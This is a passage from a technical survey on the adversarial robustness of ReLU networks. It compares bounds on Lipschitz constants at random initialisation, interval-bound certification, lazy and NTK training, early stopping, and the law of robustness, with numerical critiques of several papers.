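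Huang and colleagues extend the bound to convolutions by writing each one as a large matrix. The proof then applies the formula for independent entries, although the matrix repeats a few filter weights many times and is zero elsewhere. The resulting factor depends on the side length of the image instead of the size of the filter. For a 3×3 convolution with 160 channels on a 32×32 image, it is about 29 under He initialisation, so the bound grows even faster. To connect the theorem with trained networks, they plot the weights of an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 and check that the distribution looks Gaussian. But the bound on the spectral norm also requires the weights to be independent, which a histogram can't show. Training can line up the sensitive directions of successive layers without changing the histogram much.

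### The actual size of the Lipschitz constant

Geuchen et al. and Dirksen et al. give upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Both study networks with a single output score under NTK initialisation, where the gradient at a fixed input has a norm of about √d. Dividing their bounds by √d gives the bounds for ordinary He initialisation, up to a constant factor.

For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is of order √d, with almost no condition on the width and none on the biases. The lower bound has a short proof. Without the ReLU, the network is linear; let v be the direction in which it is steepest. Far out along v, the ReLU network's active units are those whose weighted sums increase along v, and far out along −v, they are those whose sums decrease along v. The slopes along v in these two regions add up to the slope of the linear network,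 so at least one of them is at least half as steep. The slope of the linear network is the length of a random vector with d entries, which is of order √d.

This argument fails with a second hidden layer, as the one-unit example shows. For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound of √d/4 from the gradient at a single point, provided the width is at least of order dL². Their upper bound is larger by a factor of about 2√2 for each hidden layer, and by smaller factors that depend on depth and on the logarithm of the width. The 2√2 appears again because their proof uses the product of the spectral norms to limit how far the hidden layers can stretch a perturbation. The exponential gap therefore came from the method of proof, and it was unclear whether the constant grew with depth.

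Dirksen and colleagues close the gap for wide networks without biases:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \asymp \sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

where ≍ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. (They count hidden layers instead of weight matrices, which affects only the constant.) Under ordinary He initialisation this becomes √ln(eL), which depends on neither width nor input dimension. Going from 10 layers to 100 raises it by 30%. Depth therefore does make the worst-case slope of a random network larger, but so slowly that it hardly matters in practice.

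The logarithm arises because the Lipschitz constant is the maximum of many Gaussian variables. With the hidden layers fixed, let g be the Gaussian vector of output weights. The slope of the score at x in direction z is the inner product of g with a response vector, which describes how the last hidden layer changes as the input moves from x in direction z. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these inner products. In a wide network every response vector has bounded length, so each inner product is Gaussian with bounded variance. The largest of N nearly independent Gaussian variables grows as √(2 ln N), so the Lipschitz constant depends on the number of clearly different response vectors.

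When two inputs are separated by a small angle θ, about a fraction θ/π of the units in each layer are active for only one of them, and the cosine between the two response vectors shrinks by a factor of about 1 − θ/π. Over L layers, these changes become substantial once θ reaches about 1/L. A sphere in d dimensions has room for roughly $L^d$ points at that spacing, a number whose logarithm is d ln L. A deeper network therefore has more distinct gradients, and the steepest of them is a little steeper. Dirksen and colleagues make the count rigorous with Dudley's inequality for the upper bound and Sudakov's inequality for the lower one, both standard tools for the maximum of many Gaussian variables.

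The lower bound is recent, and an earlier preprint by the same group proved only √d, which left open whether the logarithmic factor was necessary. Dirksen and colleagues report that they gave the preprint to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked whether the gap could be closed. The model suggested comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points instead of studying the gradient, and drafted a proof, which they then checked and rewrote.

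The theorem applies only to very wide networks. The width must be at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL), or dL⁴ ln²(eL) for the upper bound alone. For CIFAR-10 and three hidden layers, these come to 4.7 million and 1.1 million units per layer, even if the unspecified constants are 1. No practical network comes close to either width, though both are much smaller than the width of order d⁴L needed for the upper bound in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2021). In deep and narrow networks, random fluctuations in the gradient become large, and the formula may fail.

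### Other norms and biases

Dirksen and colleagues prove matching bounds for every ℓp norm, and the behaviour changes at p = 2. The following table gives the order of magnitude of the largest slope under ordinary He initialisation, leaving out constants. The middle column is for one fixed input, and the last is the maximum over all inputs.

| Perturbation measured in | One fixed input | All inputs |
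|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √(ln d / d) | √ln(eL) |
| ℓ2 | 1 | √ln(eL) |
| ℓ∞ | √d | √(d ln(eL)) |

In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the network is more sensitive at the worst input than at a typical one by a factor of only √ln(eL). An attacker who could choose any image would therefore gain little over one who had to perturb a given image.

An ℓ1 perturbation of a given size has the most effect when it changes only the most sensitive pixel, so the slope equals the largest entry of the gradient in absolute value. At a fixed CIFAR-10 image, this is around 0.09. But the network has so many distinct gradients that, at some input, the slope for one pixel is of order 1. Testing a random network at typical images would therefore be a poor way to estimate its Lipschitz constant for ℓ1 perturbations.

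Adding biases cannot lower the constant. Far from the origin, the weighted sums are so large that the biases no longer matter, so the network with biases has all the slopes of the bias-free network. The lower bounds therefore hold for any biases. The upper bound becomes weaker when the biases are drawn from a fixed, symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, with √L + √ln m replacing √ln(eL). At depth 100, √L is 10 while √ln(eL) is 2.4.

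It isn't known whether the growth with √L is real, and the proof gives some reason to doubt it. To find the region where the biases matter, Dirksen and colleagues bound how far the effect of a bias can spread by assuming that each layer stretches it by a factor of up to 3. The radius of that region then grows as $3^L$, and the bound depends on the square root of its logarithm, which grows as √L. This is the product of norms again, but it loosens the bound much less here.

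The size of the biases does not affect worst-case sensitivity. Multiplying every bias by a constant α gives a network whose output at αx is α times the original output at x, so it has the same slope at αx as the original has at x.

### Why a small step changes the class

Under He initialisation, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is close to 1 and the score is of order 1, so a perturbation of length 1 can change the score by as much as the score itself. If the entries of x have a typical size of 1, the norm of x is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so this perturbation is less than 2% of the length of the image.

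This can be made more precise for networks without biases, which satisfy f(x) = ∇f(x)·x because multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows, as part of its proof, that the gradient of a random network at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction. Dividing the score by the norm of the gradient therefore gives the component of x along a random direction, which is about ‖x‖/√d times a standard Gaussian variable, whatever the network's width, depth and weight variance. If the network is linear near x, the absolute value of this component is also the distance to the decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, that value is below 1.2% of the image's norm in half of all random networks and below 3.5% in 95% of them.

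The hard part is proving that the network is nearly linear over such a step. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved this for networks in which each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. With one hidden layer, this means far fewer hidden units than input values. They conjectured that the condition was unnecessary.

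Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, confirmed most of the conjecture for one hidden layer. With a smooth activation function, the network's second derivatives are about 1/√d in size. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, and the gradient stays almost constant over any distance much shorter than √d. One step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the score, even though the function may be very complicated further away.

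A ReLU network has no useful second derivative, since its slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the total effect of all the units that switch within a given distance of the input. This works if the width is above d log² d, up to a constant, and below roughly $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Neither this result nor that of Daniely and Schacham covered widths close to d or exponentially wide networks.

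Bubeck and colleagues also note that for the ReLU, their proof still works if the gradient is replaced by a single direction that doesn't depend on the input. This is because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so the network is the sum of two functions. The first is linear, so its steepest direction is the same everywhere. The second gives x and −x the same output and has almost no systematic slope in that direction. An attacker who knew the weights could therefore compute one perturbation in advance and, by adding or subtracting it, change the predicted class of almost any given input.

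Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of hidden layers. Their main condition is that the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, is at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. This allows layers to widen and narrow in any order. The relative length of the perturbation is again of order 1/√d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

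Narrow layers matter in this proof because they set the distance over which the network is nearly linear. Relative to the signal, a worst-case input perturbation of length R can grow to about R divided by the square root of the narrowest width so far, ignoring logarithms. If this ratio is small, few units in any later layer switch on or off, and the gradient barely changes. The network is therefore nearly linear within a distance of roughly the square root of the narrowest width, and the attacker needs to move only a distance of order 1.

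The table compares what these results require.

| Result | Hidden layers | Width condition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | One or more | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth activation | One | Less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | One | Above d log² d, below about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | One gradient step |
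| Bartlett and colleagues, ReLU | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |

According to Geuchen and colleagues, Montanari and Wu (2022) later removed the restriction on width and covered a much broader class of activation functions. Greater width therefore does not protect a random network against small perturbations.

All of these results concern large dimensions. In the proof by Bartlett and colleagues, the power of the logarithm is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Since the logarithm of 3,072 is about 8, even one hidden layer would need more than $10^{200}$ units, so the theorem covers no network that anyone could build. The simple calculation for CIFAR-10 above is a better guide to networks of realistic size, but it assumes the near-linearity that the theorem is meant to establish.

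### Very deep networks

The condition of fixed depth can't be dropped altogether. Bartlett and colleagues also consider networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same, very large width. With probability at least 0.9, every pair of inputs x and y on the unit sphere satisfies

$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}}.$$

For large d the right side is below 1, so the score has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. Without biases, the length of the input doesn't affect the sign, so the network gives every input the same class and no adversarial examples exist. This happens because angles converge from layer to layer. The new result is that they converge for all inputs at once, including any an attacker might choose.

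These networks also meet the width condition of Dirksen and colleagues. Their Lipschitz constant is therefore larger, relative to the size of the score, than that of a shallow network, even though no perturbation can change their predictions. The two theorems are compatible because the steep stretches are very short. On the unit sphere, the score can be as steep as √(d ln L) times its own size, but it can vary by only a fraction √(log d / d) in total, so a stretch that steep can't be longer than about 1/d. The Lipschitz constant of random networks can thus grow with depth while their predictions become less vulnerable.

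For CIFAR-10, d³ is about 29 billion layers, so the theorem doesn't describe real networks either. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and d³ layers. For very wide networks, the factor 1 − θ/π gives a rough estimate. A step of length ‖x‖/√d turns the input by an angle of 1/√d, which changes the gradient substantially only once the depth L reaches about π√d, or about 170 layers for CIFAR-10. Wide random networks of ordinary depth should therefore be close to linear over the step an attacker needs. The estimate fails when the layers are narrow enough for random fluctuations to matter.

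### Interval bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A proof needs an upper bound on how far the scores can move, and interval bounds are among the fastest to compute. The calculation starts with the range that each pixel may take, such as its value plus or minus 8/255. These ranges are used to compute the range of every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

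Certified training replaces the attack in adversarial training with bounds of this kind. It computes an upper bound on the worst loss within the allowed region and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The bound therefore has to be reasonably tight when training starts, but it is loose in a network with random weights.

Suppose that all m inputs to a layer have ranges of the same width r. The range of a unit with weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ has width $r\sum_i |w_i|$, since the extreme case moves each input in the direction that suits the sign of its weight. A Gaussian weight with standard deviation β has an average absolute value of β√(2/π). Under He initialisation, the layer therefore multiplies the width of the ranges by

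$$m\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{m}{\pi}},$$

which is 36 for m = 1,000. The ReLU then halves the average width. (Reversing the signs of a unit's weights turns the range from a to b into the range from −b to −a. After the ReLU, the widths of these two ranges add up to b − a.) Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the average width by √(m/π), or about 18. The expected length of a real perturbation stays the same.

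For a single layer, the bound is exact for each unit taken separately, because some perturbation really does push that unit to the end of its range. But different units need different perturbations, and no single input can push them all to their limits together. The calculation for the next layer treats them as if it could. The error compounds with every layer. For a whole He network with one score, the expected half-width of the final range is

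$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi}}\left(\frac{m}{\pi}\right)^{(L-1)/2}.$$

To first order, the largest change that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can cause is 2ε√(d/π). Interval bounds are therefore too large by a factor of √(m/π) for each hidden layer. With CIFAR-10 images, a width of 1,024, a depth of 4 and ε = 8/255, the score has a typical size of about 1, the largest change is about 2, and the interval bound is about 11,500. At depth 10, the bound is 200 billion times too large.

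Interval bounds get looser as the network gets wider, whereas the product of spectral norms is too large by a factor of 2√2 per hidden layer at any width. A wider random network is much harder to certify with interval bounds, even though it is no more sensitive.

A smaller initial variance can stop the ranges from growing. Setting the average growth per hidden layer to 1 requires

$$\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{m}{2} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{m}.$$

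At m = 1,000, this is 0.0025, compared with 0.045 for He initialisation. The bounds and the loss computed from them then start at a manageable size, but the signal also shrinks by a factor of about 18 in every hidden layer. In a network without biases, rescaling a layer multiplies the scores and their ranges by the same amount, so no extra predictions can be certified before training, and this initialisation can only make training easier to start.

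Tighter bounds require changing the pattern of the weights, not their scale. The bounds are loose because positive and negative weights cancel in the real network but not in the sum of absolute values. If every weight were positive, brightening all the pixels would push every unit to its upper limit at once, and the interval bounds would be exact. But such a network could never lower a score when a pixel becomes brighter, so it would be a poor image classifier.

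## Width and depth when training barely moves the weights

In lazy training the weights stay close to their random starting values, so some results about random networks carry over to trained ones. The usual method splits the trained network's input gradient into the gradient before training and the change from training, then bounds each part. Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both use this method but reach opposite conclusions about width.

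For a ReLU network without biases, the gradient of the scores is a product of matrices:

$$\nabla_x f(x)^\top = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

Each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Training changes the product by moving the weights and by switching units on or off.

### A bound that grows with width

Wu and colleagues consider a network with H hidden layers of width m. They fix the first and last layers and allow each remaining weight matrix to move by at most R/√m, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Their Lemma 4.2 bounds the gradient of the loss at every point x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of a given input:

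$$\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x'),y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH}).$$

The lemma holds with high probability if the loss is Lipschitz, m is at least d and at least of order H log H, and

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt m} + \varepsilon \le \frac{c}{H^6(\log m)^3}$$

for a small constant c. The proof bounds the change in the gradient by order $(R/\sqrt m+\varepsilon)^{1/3}H^2\sqrt{m\log m}$. The condition above keeps this below √(mH), which is the bound on the gradient before training.

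The growth with width therefore comes entirely from the estimate for the random network, and that estimate is loose. Under NTK initialisation with a single score, the gradient at a fixed input has a norm of about √d at any width, or 55 for CIFAR-10. With three hidden layers, √(mH) is 96 at a width of 3,072 and 960 at a hundred times that width. The extra factor of √m is the length of the vector of output weights. The bound covers the case where this vector lines up with the direction the hidden layers amplify most, which almost never happens with random output weights. The estimate is still loose at the worst input, since Dirksen and colleagues' result for wide random networks does not depend on width.

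Wu and colleagues use the lemma to explain why wider networks have a smaller stable fraction after adversarial training with the same λ. But the lemma does not involve λ, and its proof uses only the limit on how far the weights move, so it applies equally to networks trained without adversarial examples. The lemma has no bearing on Wu and colleagues' measurements of adversarially trained networks, which are separate evidence.

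The condition on the width is also far out of reach. If R and c are both 1 and the perturbation is negligible, it becomes $m/(\log m)^6 \ge H^{12}$:

| Hidden layers H | Smallest width allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 million |
| 2 | 2 trillion |
| 10 | 2 × 10²² |
| 34 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The widest layers of a WideResNet-34-10 have 640 channels. The cap on ε is just as restrictive. For inputs of length 1, two hidden layers and a width of 1,024, it limits perturbations to 0.00005. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes the image by at least 3% of its length, over 600 times that limit.

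### A bound that rises and then falls

Zhu and colleagues bound average sensitivity instead, for inputs of length 1 and a network trained with squared loss. Let the middle layers have weights of standard deviation β, and let γ = β√(m/2), which is 1 under He and NTK initialisation and 1/√2 under LeCun initialisation. Their Theorem 1 states that, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \lesssim \left(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\right)\gamma^{L-2},$$

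where o is the number of classes. Under He initialisation this becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

The term √(o/d) describes the network before training. It is close to exact, since a direct calculation gives √(2o/d) for the root-mean-square response to a random perturbation. Only the exponential term, which bounds the change made by training, depends on width and depth.

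Zhu and colleagues derive this training term from a lemma of Allen-Zhu and colleagues. The lemma bounds the change in the gradient when no weight matrix moves by more than ω. The bound grows with ω and fails with a probability of about $e^{-m/L^3-\omega^2}$. Zhu and colleagues then integrate this probability over all possible sizes of the change to get the expected change in the gradient.

The training term is proportional to $\sqrt m\,e^{-m/L^3}$, which is largest at m = L³/2. The table below gives the peaks for MNIST (784 pixels, ten classes), leaving out constant factors.

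| Depth L | Width at the peak | Weights at that width | Training term at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3,200 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 32 | 27,000 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 108 | 132,000 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 596,000 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.4 million | 15.3 |

The value of √(o/d) is 0.11. With ten layers, the training term falls below this value at a width of about 6,700, and at larger widths the bound hardly depends on depth. The claim that depth hurts under He initialisation therefore applies only to networks that are narrow for their depth.

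Zhu and colleagues call the rising side of the curve under-parameterised and the falling side over-parameterised, but the number of training examples doesn't appear in the theorem. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the ten-layer network at its peak has 40 times as many weights as images and is already heavily over-parameterised by the usual definition.

### Comparing the orders

Zhu and colleagues set their bound beside those of Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, using NTK initialisation and assuming that the width is much larger than d and o. For a single score and a width of 1,024, with constants left out, the expressions give:

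| Bound | Order | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt m$ | 360 | 185,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | $L^2m^{1/3}\sqrt{\log m}+\sqrt{mL}$ | 490 | 2,750 |
| Zhu and colleagues | $\sqrt{L^3m}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ | 1 | 364 |

Where Wu and colleagues' width condition holds, their expression reduces to √(mL).

The comparison is unfair to the earlier bounds. Both limit the gradient norm, and so the effect of the worst perturbation, but Zhu and colleagues use them unchanged as bounds on average sensitivity. A random perturbation moves the output only about 1/√d as much as the worst one, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, √d is 28, so correcting for this lowers Wu and colleagues' figures to about 17 and 98. The training term in Zhu and colleagues' own bound also includes an unnecessary factor of √d. Removing it would lower their total at ten layers to about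 14.

### Why the training term cannot vanish

The theorem implies that training barely changes the gradient of a very wide network, but such a network could not have learned anything. Without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x both before and after training, so if x has length 1, the output at x can't change by more than the gradient does. With four layers, a width of 1,024 and MNIST inputs, the training term is about one millionth. Yet the starting scores have a typical size of 0.05 and the correct class has a label of 1, so a network that fits the labels must change some scores by nearly 1. The unspecified constants could change the width at which this conflict appears, but it always appears once the network is wide enough.

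Zhu and colleagues integrate the probability estimate from zero, but under He initialisation it holds only for gradient changes larger than √(2m/d). For smaller changes, the formula makes ω² negative. Over that range, the probability is known only to be at most 1, which adds √(2m/d) to the bound. The corrected bound grows with the square root of the width and never falls, just as Wu and colleagues' does.

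The rising side has a different problem, because the lemma requires the input dimension d to be at most of order m/(L log m). If the constant is 1, this limits inputs to about eight values at the ten-layer peak of 500 units, while MNIST inputs have 784. A ten-layer network would need a width of roughly 90,000 to meet the condition on MNIST.

Neither theorem establishes how the sensitivity of a lazy network changes with width, so the two don't disagree about it. Sensitivity may not grow with width, since a more careful proof might remove the √m, as Dirksen and colleagues did for random networks.

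Kernel theory gives a better answer for very wide networks. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, use the fact that a wide enough ReLU network follows a fixed predictor throughout training. This predictor comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's output at two inputs responds to changes in the weights. With high probability, the outputs of the predictor and a network of width $m$ differ by at most order $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$, at every input in a bounded region and at every moment of training. The predictor doesn't depend on width, so the effect of any perturbation of a fixed size approaches a constant as the network gets wider. But the bound shrinks slowly, and halving it takes a network about 4,096 times as wide, ignoring the logarithm.

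### The experiments on width

Zhu and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST with fully connected networks of eleven widths, from 16 to 16,384, and depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They trained each network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with stochastic gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss. They report that, under He initialisation, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased at all five depths. Convolutional networks behaved similarly, with larger differences between depths. In residual networks, the rise and fall was barely visible.

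The two-layer result doesn't match the formula as written. The formula predicts a peak at 4 units, which is narrower than any network tested, so sensitivity should have fallen over the whole range. An unknown constant in the exponent could explain this by moving all the peaks by the same factor, but a ten-layer network should still peak at 125 times the width of a two-layer one. Since the tested widths span a factor of 1,024, all five peaks fit inside the range only if the two-layer peak lies between 16 and 131 units. In their discussion, Zhu and colleagues check only that the curves have the predicted shape.

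The rise may have other causes. Random fluctuations lower the average gradient norm of narrow, deep networks before training. By Hanin and Nica's approximation, a ten-layer network with 16 units per layer starts about 30% below the wide-network value, so part of the rise would occur without any training. Very narrow networks may also have learned less and ended up with smaller scores. Zhu and colleagues don't report accuracy at each width and depth, which would help to separate these explanations.

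It's also unclear how lazy the deeper networks were, because Zhu and colleagues measured the weights' movement relative to their starting size only in two-layer networks. There, under He initialisation, this ratio was small, stayed almost constant during training and decreased with width, as expected.

### Does depth help under LeCun initialisation?

Zhu and colleagues' bound falls exponentially with depth under LeCun initialisation, and average sensitivity also fell with depth in their experiments. Before training, the fall comes only from the change in output scale already described, but the theorem covers trained networks.

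Its proof rewrites the LeCun network as a He network with its output multiplied by a small constant, $2^{-L/2}$, and adjusts the learning rate so that both train identically. This step is correct, but the proof then applies the lemma for He networks as though the depth-dependent constant did not affect how far the weights must move. With ten layers, the He network's output must be 32 times larger to produce the same scores. Multiplying the output by a small constant makes training less lazy, so at a given width, adding layers under LeCun initialisation pushes the network away from the regime that the theorem assumes.

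The identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x also limits how much depth can help. If an input has length 1 and the correct class gets a score of 1, the gradient of that score has a norm of at least 1, whatever the depth or initialisation. On MNIST, a random perturbation in the ball of radius ε then changes the score by at least 0.028ε on average. For a very wide ten-layer LeCun network, the theorem's bound is about 0.005ε once the constants are restored, which is too small for a network that fits its labels to satisfy.

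Small starting weights could still bring a more modest benefit. Lazy training leaves much of the random starting gradient in place, and what remains makes the network more sensitive without helping it to classify. Its norm is √2 per score under He initialisation but only 0.04 in a ten-layer LeCun network. Removing it would be a real improvement, but ten LeCun layers already remove nearly all of it, so further layers would add almost nothing.

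The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because Zhu and colleagues give no accuracy for the LeCun networks. They acknowledge that deep LeCun networks are difficult to train because the signal shrinks at every layer. At a depth of ten, the gradient of a score with respect to each weight starts 23 times smaller than under He initialisation, but the standard learning rate was the same, 0.001. Some deep networks may have kept scores near zero for every image, which would also give them low average sensitivity.

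The appendix doesn't settle the question. It plots accuracy and loss for two networks, one with four layers of 32 units and one with eight layers of 64, to justify stopping training after 50 epochs. It also lists the accuracy of a 110-layer residual network under He initialisation and under a much smaller initialisation. A fair test would compare He and LeCun networks of equal accuracy and divide the change in the scores by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

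### Vulnerability after lazy training

The leftover random gradient may also explain why lazy networks are easy to attack. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the results on adversarial examples in random networks to lazily trained ones. It shows that over-parameterised networks can be guaranteed to train efficiently and generalise well, yet still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step.

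A rough calculation shows how a network can predict well and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. It assumes a network with one score, NTK initialisation, d-dimensional inputs of length 1 and labels of −1 and 1. The network's starting gradient has a norm of about √d. Fitting the label of an input x means changing the score by about 1, and changing the gradient by about 1 in the direction of x is enough to do this. If training does little more than this, the random starting gradient remains almost intact. A step of length 1/√d against it then lowers the score by about 1, which brings a score of 1 down to the decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, the step is 1.8% of the length of the image.

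The scale of the starting weights matters here, unlike before training, because fitting the labels fixes the size of the scores. A network that started with a larger output scale therefore has a larger random gradient relative to its scores. With inputs of length 1, a He network starts with a gradient norm of only √2, which is comparable to what fitting the labels requires. The rough calculation therefore doesn't show that its predictions are fragile.

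### When to stop training

Hou and colleagues remove the random part altogether. They build the network from two identical copies and subtract the output of one from that of the other, so that the initial output and its gradient are zero everywhere. This leaves the effect of fitting the data, which they study for regression. The labels are $y_i = f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$, where f* is the true function and $\xi_i$ is random noise, and the inputs lie in the unit cube in d dimensions. They measure error by the adversarial risk

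$$R_A = \mathbb E\left[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r} |\hat f(x') - f^*(x)|^2\right],$$

where $\hat f$ is the trained predictor and the average runs over training sets and test inputs.

They first work out the best that any method could achieve. Suppose that f* belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness s, which roughly means that it has s square-integrable derivatives. With n training examples, the smallest possible worst-case risk, called the minimax risk, is of order

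$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The part with r remains no matter how much data there is, because the true function varies within the attack radius. The other part is the usual error of learning from noisy examples.

A very wide network reaches this rate under ordinary training on unattacked inputs if s is above d/2 and gradient descent, run with infinitely small steps, stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. Stopping early keeps the fitted function smooth enough that a small change in the input can't change the output much.

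If training continues indefinitely, the network fits every noisy label exactly. It converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the smoothest function through all the data points as the kernel measures smoothness. Hou and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise and a bounded f*, its adversarial risk satisfies

$$R_A \ge D\log(n r^d)$$

for large n, where D is a positive constant. The risk therefore grows without limit if $nr^d$ does. Up to a constant, $nr^d$ is the number of training points within reach of the attacker. At each of those points the interpolant reproduces the noise, so the attacker can move the input to the point with the largest error. The square of the largest of N Gaussian errors grows as log N. More data makes the attack stronger, because it puts more noisy points within reach.

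Depth and width barely affect these results. For any network with at least two hidden layers, the kernel's function space is the Sobolev space of smoothness (d+1)/2. Depth can change the constants but not the rates, and width affects only how closely the network follows the kernel predictor. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights can therefore differ greatly in robustness if one trains for longer.

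The theorems leave a large gap between the two cases. For d = 1, s = 1 and 100 examples, the optimal stopping time is about 22. The lower bound also applies to networks that are still training, but only after time $n^{6/d+1}$, which is 10¹⁴ here.

Good accuracy on clean inputs doesn't prevent the problem. Hou and colleagues also consider a kernel with a very narrow spike added at each training point. Earlier work showed that its interpolant fits all the noise and still converges to the true function in average squared error, because the spikes take up almost no space. But an attacker can move inputs onto the spikes, and the adversarial risk has the same logarithmic lower bound.

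The experiments follow the exact kernel predictor through training on three regression problems: one-dimensional synthetic data, five-dimensional synthetic data, and a diabetes dataset with ten variables. In all three, the adversarial risk fell and then rose. The rise was steep on the one-dimensional data and levelled off on the other two datasets. In another experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units was trained on ten points, and its final function had sharp peaks at the noisy ones.

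Hou and colleagues count all of these results as support for the lower bound, but only the one-dimensional data can test it. With 400 examples and the largest radius, 0.05, an attacker in one dimension has about 40 training points within reach. In five dimensions the expected number is below 0.001, so the rise there must come from ordinary overfitting.

The same difficulty applies to images. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with the ℓ2 radius of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation fills less than 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰ of the unit cube. If the images were spread out as the theorem assumes, the perturbation would not reach any training image. The guarantee for early stopping also requires f* to have more than 1,536 derivatives, and Hou and colleagues note that their results hold only for a fixed number of dimensions. Noise at nearby training points therefore probably does not explain adversarial images. In lazy networks,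 the leftover random gradient is a more likely explanation because it does not require nearby training points.

Adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs, still needs early stopping. According to Hou and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training of a wide enough lazy network can find weights nearly as robust as any near its starting point, given a suitable training time. Fu and Wang (2025) showed that robustness eventually gets worse again if this training goes on for too long.

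## Why a smooth fit to noisy data needs many parameters

A lazy network that trains for too long on noisy labels fits the noise and becomes sensitive to small perturbations. A more general result, the law of robustness, holds for any training method and shows that a smooth fit to noisy data takes many more parameters than a fit with no limit on its steepness.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

A model can usually fit n examples with about n parameters, since each example adds one equation to solve. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that, for most datasets, a network with one hidden layer of k units that fits n examples perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). Keeping the constant near 1 would then take about one hidden unit per example. Each unit has d input weights, so a smooth fit would need about nd parameters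 instead of n.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other models with p adjustable parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, whose average variance given the input is σ². Even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of σ², so a model whose training error is clearly lower has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every model f in the class satisfies

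$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sigma^2-\tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where τ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level, and $\tilde\Omega$ leaves out constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10, √(nd/p) falls from 55 at p = n to 1 at p = nd. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't get round the law, because the model has to match labels of a fixed size.

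The law is a lower bound on sensitivity, so it does not conflict with the lazy-network upper bounds that grow with width. A wide network's sensitivity could lie anywhere between the two.

### Isoperimetry

The theorem also needs an assumption about the inputs. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant K and every t ≥ 0,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cK^2}\right).$$

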